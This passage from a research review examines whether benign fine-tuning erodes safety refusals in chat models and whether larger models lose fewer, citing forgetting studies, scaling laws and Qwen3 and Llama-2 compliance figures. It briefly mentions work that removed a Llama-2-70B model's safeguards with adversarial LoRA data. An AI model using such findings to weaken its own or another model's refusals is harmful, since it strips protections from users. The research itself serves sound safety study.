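Hsiung and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of safety training matters in models like these. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, their Llama-2-7B models complied with 48.7% of harmful requests if they had earlier learned from 1,000 random safety examples, 36.7% with 5,000, and 29.7% with about 7,700. Those models had also trained on 52,000 ordinary dialogues, so general instruction tuning doesn't protect refusals by itself.

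The length of training also differs. The GSM8K runs in *Unforgotten Safety* took about 3,000 steps, compared with 200 in the runs by Cao and colleagues. But the learning rate was a quarter as high, and the LoRA settings gave the added matrices a quarter of the weight, so it isn't obvious which models changed more. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the same Llama-2 model reached only 6.2% after equally long training on 5,000 film-review examples. Those examples only ask whether a review is positive or negative, which the model may learn quickly and then change little. A worked maths solution gives it many more tokens to learn from, so the same number of examples may change the model more.

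Two results don't fit a simple division between released models and models that researchers aligned themselves. He et al. found 41.0% harmful compliance in the released Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on only 100 random GSM8K problems, although the standard deviation across seeds was 17.5 points. The other result involves OLMo-2-13B, a released model with several stages of post-training, which GSM8K seems to have changed unusually broadly. A probe for request length normally kept 99% of its separation at the request's last token, but it kept only 75% in OLMo after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a sign of general overwriting.

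A direct comparison would be to fine-tune two models on the same maths problems, with the same prompt format and training settings, and score both with the same judge. One model would be Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the other would be the pretrained Llama-2-7B after the safety training from *Unforgotten Safety*. If the large difference remained, it would have to come from how the two models had learned to refuse.

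## Do larger models lose less?

Several studies have found that larger neural networks forget less. If this also applies to chat models, and if models lose refusals by forgetting them, a larger model should keep more of its refusals after the same harmless fine-tuning. The evidence suggests that larger models keep more of their refusals in one model family and fewer in another. Researchers also disagree about whether size reduces forgetting in general.

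### Size and forgetting in general

The best-known evidence that larger models forget less comes from Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million pictures, then fine-tuned them to recognise five kinds of object, such as cats and airplanes, and afterwards five other kinds. Learning the second set reduced accuracy on the first by about 6.5 points in a model with 5.7 million parameters, but by less than half a point in one with 86.7 million.

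Models of different sizes may need different learning rates, so Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned each one at several rates and recorded its accuracy on the old and new tasks throughout. They used these measurements to find each model's "forgetting frontier", the best accuracy it could reach on the new task for any given accuracy on the old one. The frontier improved with size in pretrained models, but networks trained from scratch forgot about as much at every size.

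This order of training resembles a chat model's, with the first set of objects standing in for refusals. But each set had its own output layer, so learning the second set could not overwrite the first set's output layer. A chat model produces refusals and helpful answers through the same output layer. Larger models also forgot less in a version with one shared output layer, but both tasks in that version used the same labels (dolphins in the first task and whales in the second both counted as aquatic mammals). The model did not have to learn a new response that competed with an old one in either version.

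Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, training them on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy on the two datasets rose with size, though larger models predict text better to begin with. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that width, one component of size, had a large effect on forgetting.

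A year later, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. Their forgetting score is the drop in a test result as a share of its starting value, averaged over the five stages. The last column uses a different calculation on the same results to give the share of the model's lead over guessing, which scores 25% on these tests, that it had lost by the end.

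| BLOOMZ size | Knowledge test, start and end | Forgetting score | Reading test, start and end | Forgetting score | Reading lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2, 23.8 | 9.5% | 36.8, 27.3 | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7, 24.5 | 10.7% | 42.7, 30.1 | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0, 24.3 | 14.6% | 48.3, 31.4 | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1, 25.6 | 18.4% | 48.8, 33.1 | 26.8% | 66% |

On the knowledge test, every model ended close to guessing. The largest lost the most because it started with the highest score, an explanation Luo and colleagues also suggest. On the reading test, the largest model lost the smallest share of its initial lead over guessing. The study is therefore weak evidence that larger models forget more.

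### Scaling laws for forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to quantities such as its size and the amount of data. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256. The study measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the words that the original would have chosen in encyclopaedia articles. Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

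$$L_{\text{forget}} \approx s - c\, L_{\text{user}}$$

The constants $s$ and $c$ depend on the dataset. The line accounted for about 95% of the variation in forgetting on one dataset and 97% on the other. Kalajdzievski infers that larger models forget more because they learn the new data better. That is plausible, but the experiments used a single model and varied only the number of weights trained.

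Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, did vary the size, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and found that it followed

$$\text{forgetting} \approx A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens in the fine-tuning data, and $p$ is the share of pretraining text mixed into that data. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. For legal documents, $\alpha$ is 0.78 and $B$ is 263, so a model ten times larger would have a first term about 83% smaller. The formula also expresses replay in terms of size. Mixing in 1% of pretraining text has the same effect as making the model 3.6 times larger, which cuts the first term by about 63%.

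Part of the benefit of size in this law may come from a lower learning rate, because Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned the two largest models at about a third of the rate they used for the others. The law also describes how well models retain what they learned first and from the most data, whereas they usually learn to refuse late in training and from little data.

Two newer studies of chat models found no clear benefit from larger size. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions, using a range of training settings. The larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost a substantial part of them when trained to high accuracy on the science questions.

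*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent link between size and forgetting in seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. All were trained with the same settings on legal or medical data mixed with general examples. The largest, a Qwen3 model, kept its scores for factual knowledge and following instructions after legal training, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. The tests include harmful requests, but the finding about size covers all the abilities together, so the loss of refusals could still depend on size.

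*The Importance of Being Lazy* finds that the effect of size depends on how much training changes a network's internal features, which may explain the disagreement. It also describes earlier work in which longer training removed the benefit of size, so a large model might look robust after a short run but not after a long one.

General forgetting can also be a poor guide to the loss of refusals. Kalajdzievski checked responses to 50 harmful requests by hand. The original model refused 32 of them, compared with 24 after training on news articles and 16 after training on OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers. Yet training on news articles damaged the model's reasoning more. A law that predicts how much knowledge or reasoning a model loses may therefore be of little use for predicting the loss of refusals.

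### Refusals in models of different sizes

Cao and colleagues provide the best series for comparing refusals across sizes. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with the same LoRA settings. Among the runs that weakened refusals by at least 10 points, harmful compliance ranged from 23.3% to 33.7% for the 8B model, 13.2% to 35.8% for the 14B model and 13.2% to 21.9% for the 32B model. These ranges exclude two 14B runs on instruction data that fell just short of the threshold. The averages below include every run.

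The last row shows a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | Average rise on these three | Average rise on all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 25.6% | 28.3% | 28.4% | 24.3 points | 14.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 17.4 points | 10.4 points |
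| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 15.3% | 15.0 points | 8.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 19.3% | 15.2% | 19.2% | 17.2 points | 10.6 points |

The difference between the smallest and largest models is unlikely to be noise, because all nine runs of the 8B model on instruction data ended with higher compliance than any of the nine 32B runs. The difference between 14B and 32B is much less certain. It depends on a single 14B run on Code-Alpaca that reached 35.8%. Without that run, the average rise at 14B would be 15.3 points, almost the same as at 32B.

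The models in the series also differ in more than size. According to Qwen's technical report, the developers trained the 8B and 14B models to imitate larger Qwen3 models, but gave the 32B model its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The mixture-of-experts model comes from a later release. Post-training can have a large effect on forgetting. Luo and colleagues found a forgetting score for knowledge of 34.6% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 18.1% for Alpaca-7B, a version that had already had general instruction tuning. That gap is larger than the one between their smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

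Differences between families are also larger than the trend within Qwen3. On the same three instruction datasets, compliance rose by an average of 43.0 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.6 in Ministral-8B, but by only 9.1 in Gemma-3-12B. Gemma lost fewer refusals than Qwen3-32B, a model more than twice its size. A chart that mixed families could show almost any relationship with size, depending on which models it included.

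The experiments by Hsiung and colleagues on similarity to safety data go against the Qwen3 trend. The researchers aligned both sizes of Llama-2 in the same way, so differences in post-training can't explain the result. When they chose the safety examples at random, the 13B model complied with more harmful requests than the 7B model, by 3 to 12 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and by 31 to 40 points after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries. Some of the gap may have existed before fine-tuning.

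Less evidence is available for commercial models and the largest models. In *Safety at One Shot*, GPT-4.1 complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on database queries than three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did. GPT-4.1 is probably much larger, but OpenAI has not published its size, and the open models complied at very different rates before fine-tuning.

Results from harmful fine-tuning can't establish whether larger models lose less safety after benign fine-tuning. Kalajdzievski cites work by Simon Lermen and colleagues, who used LoRA and adversarial data to remove the safeguards of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. This shows that a large model can lose its refusals when the training data are designed to remove them, but not how many it would lose after training on benign data such as recipes or customer emails.

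### Why the results might differ

Part of the Qwen3 trend may come from how safe each model was before fine-tuning. If we assume that the requests' distances from the point where a model complies are normally distributed, we can estimate how far fine-tuning moved each model towards compliance. On the three instruction datasets, the shift was about 1.3 standard deviations at 8B, 1.3 at 14B, 1.1 at 32B and 1.5 in the mixture-of-experts model. By this measure, the 14B model changed as much as the 8B model but started further from the point of compliance. These estimates are rough because, before fine-tuning, the models complied with only 9, 4, 6 and 2 of the 288 test requests, respectively.

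A large model could also keep refusing despite internal damage if its refusals had a wide margin to spare. Cao and colleagues found no sign of this at 32B. They measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the template's last token, just before the answer begins. The Qwen3-32B runs with weakened refusals kept 0.57 to 0.76 of the original separation, compared with 0.44 to 0.53 at 8B and 0.35 to 0.49 at 14B. The 32B model therefore seems to have lost less internally too, though models that keep the same share of the separation can comply to different degrees.

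At the same token, the larger model's internal states moved by 1.25 to 1.57 times the original distance between harmful and harmless requests, further than the 1.05 to 1.16 times at 8B. If the larger model was more robust, the reason was probably the direction of the change rather than its size. This would fit the finding by Ramasesh and colleagues that larger pretrained classifiers represent different kinds of object with less overlap, which may make it easier to learn one thing without disturbing another.

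The same LoRA settings are not equivalent across model sizes. At a fixed rank, the matrices that LoRA trains grow in proportion to a model's width, while the original matrices grow with its square, so the trained share of the weights is smaller in a wider model. The best learning rate may also differ between sizes, which matters because it can strongly affect how many refusals remain after fine-tuning.

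Another possibility is that larger models pick up new ways of answering from fewer examples. Kalajdzievski notes that earlier research on pretraining found that larger models learn more efficiently. A larger model might then have learned more of the new style and lost more refusals after the same number of examples. But the two largest Qwen3 models were among the slowest to change, so more training might have narrowed the gap between 8B and 32B.

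Ji and colleagues' argument suggests a different reason why larger models might lose more of their refusals. Larger models are often pretrained on more text, which would pull them away from what they learned from a small safety dataset. In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest. A large model could then retain its general knowledge better than a small one but its refusals worse, so both kinds of result could be right.

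The image experiments count against this idea. Ramasesh and colleagues found that more pretraining helped models keep what they learned afterwards, but performance dropped most on the pretraining task itself. After fine-tuning on pictures of house numbers, accuracy on the original pictures fell from about 48% to 30% in the largest transformer and from 27% to below 1% in the smallest. Larger models kept more of both their early and late learning, but these were image classifiers far smaller than any chat model.

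### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A better test would compare several sizes of one model, all pretrained on the same text and aligned with the same data and method. The Llama-2 experiments come closest, but they cover only two sizes. The models should also refuse by similar margins before fine-tuning, because two models that both comply with 2% of harmful requests may differ greatly in how close they are to complying with the rest.

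The Qwen3 series compares models after equal numbers of steps but doesn't measure how well each one learned the new data. Researchers could fine-tune each size at several learning rates and plot harmful compliance against performance on the user's task, which would give a forgetting frontier for refusals. If larger models had a better frontier, they would keep more refusals for the same amount of learning. If all sizes fell on the same curve, as in *RL's Razor*, a larger model that kept more refusals after equal training might have done so only because it learned less.

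Average rates can also hide changes that cancel out. In one of Kalajdzievski's runs, accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model's answers matched the original's only 67.2% of the time. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counts the questions a model stops getting right separately from those it starts getting right, with a correction for guessing. A study of refusals could likewise count the harmful requests a model starts answering separately from those it starts refusing. Separate counts matter most for models such as Ministral-8B, which answered many harmful requests even before fine-tuning.

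The comparison would also need more repeated runs. The three Qwen3-14B runs on Code-Alpaca differed only in random seed, yet ended at 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% harmful compliance. That spread is almost twice the largest difference between the average results of any two Qwen3 sizes on the same dataset.
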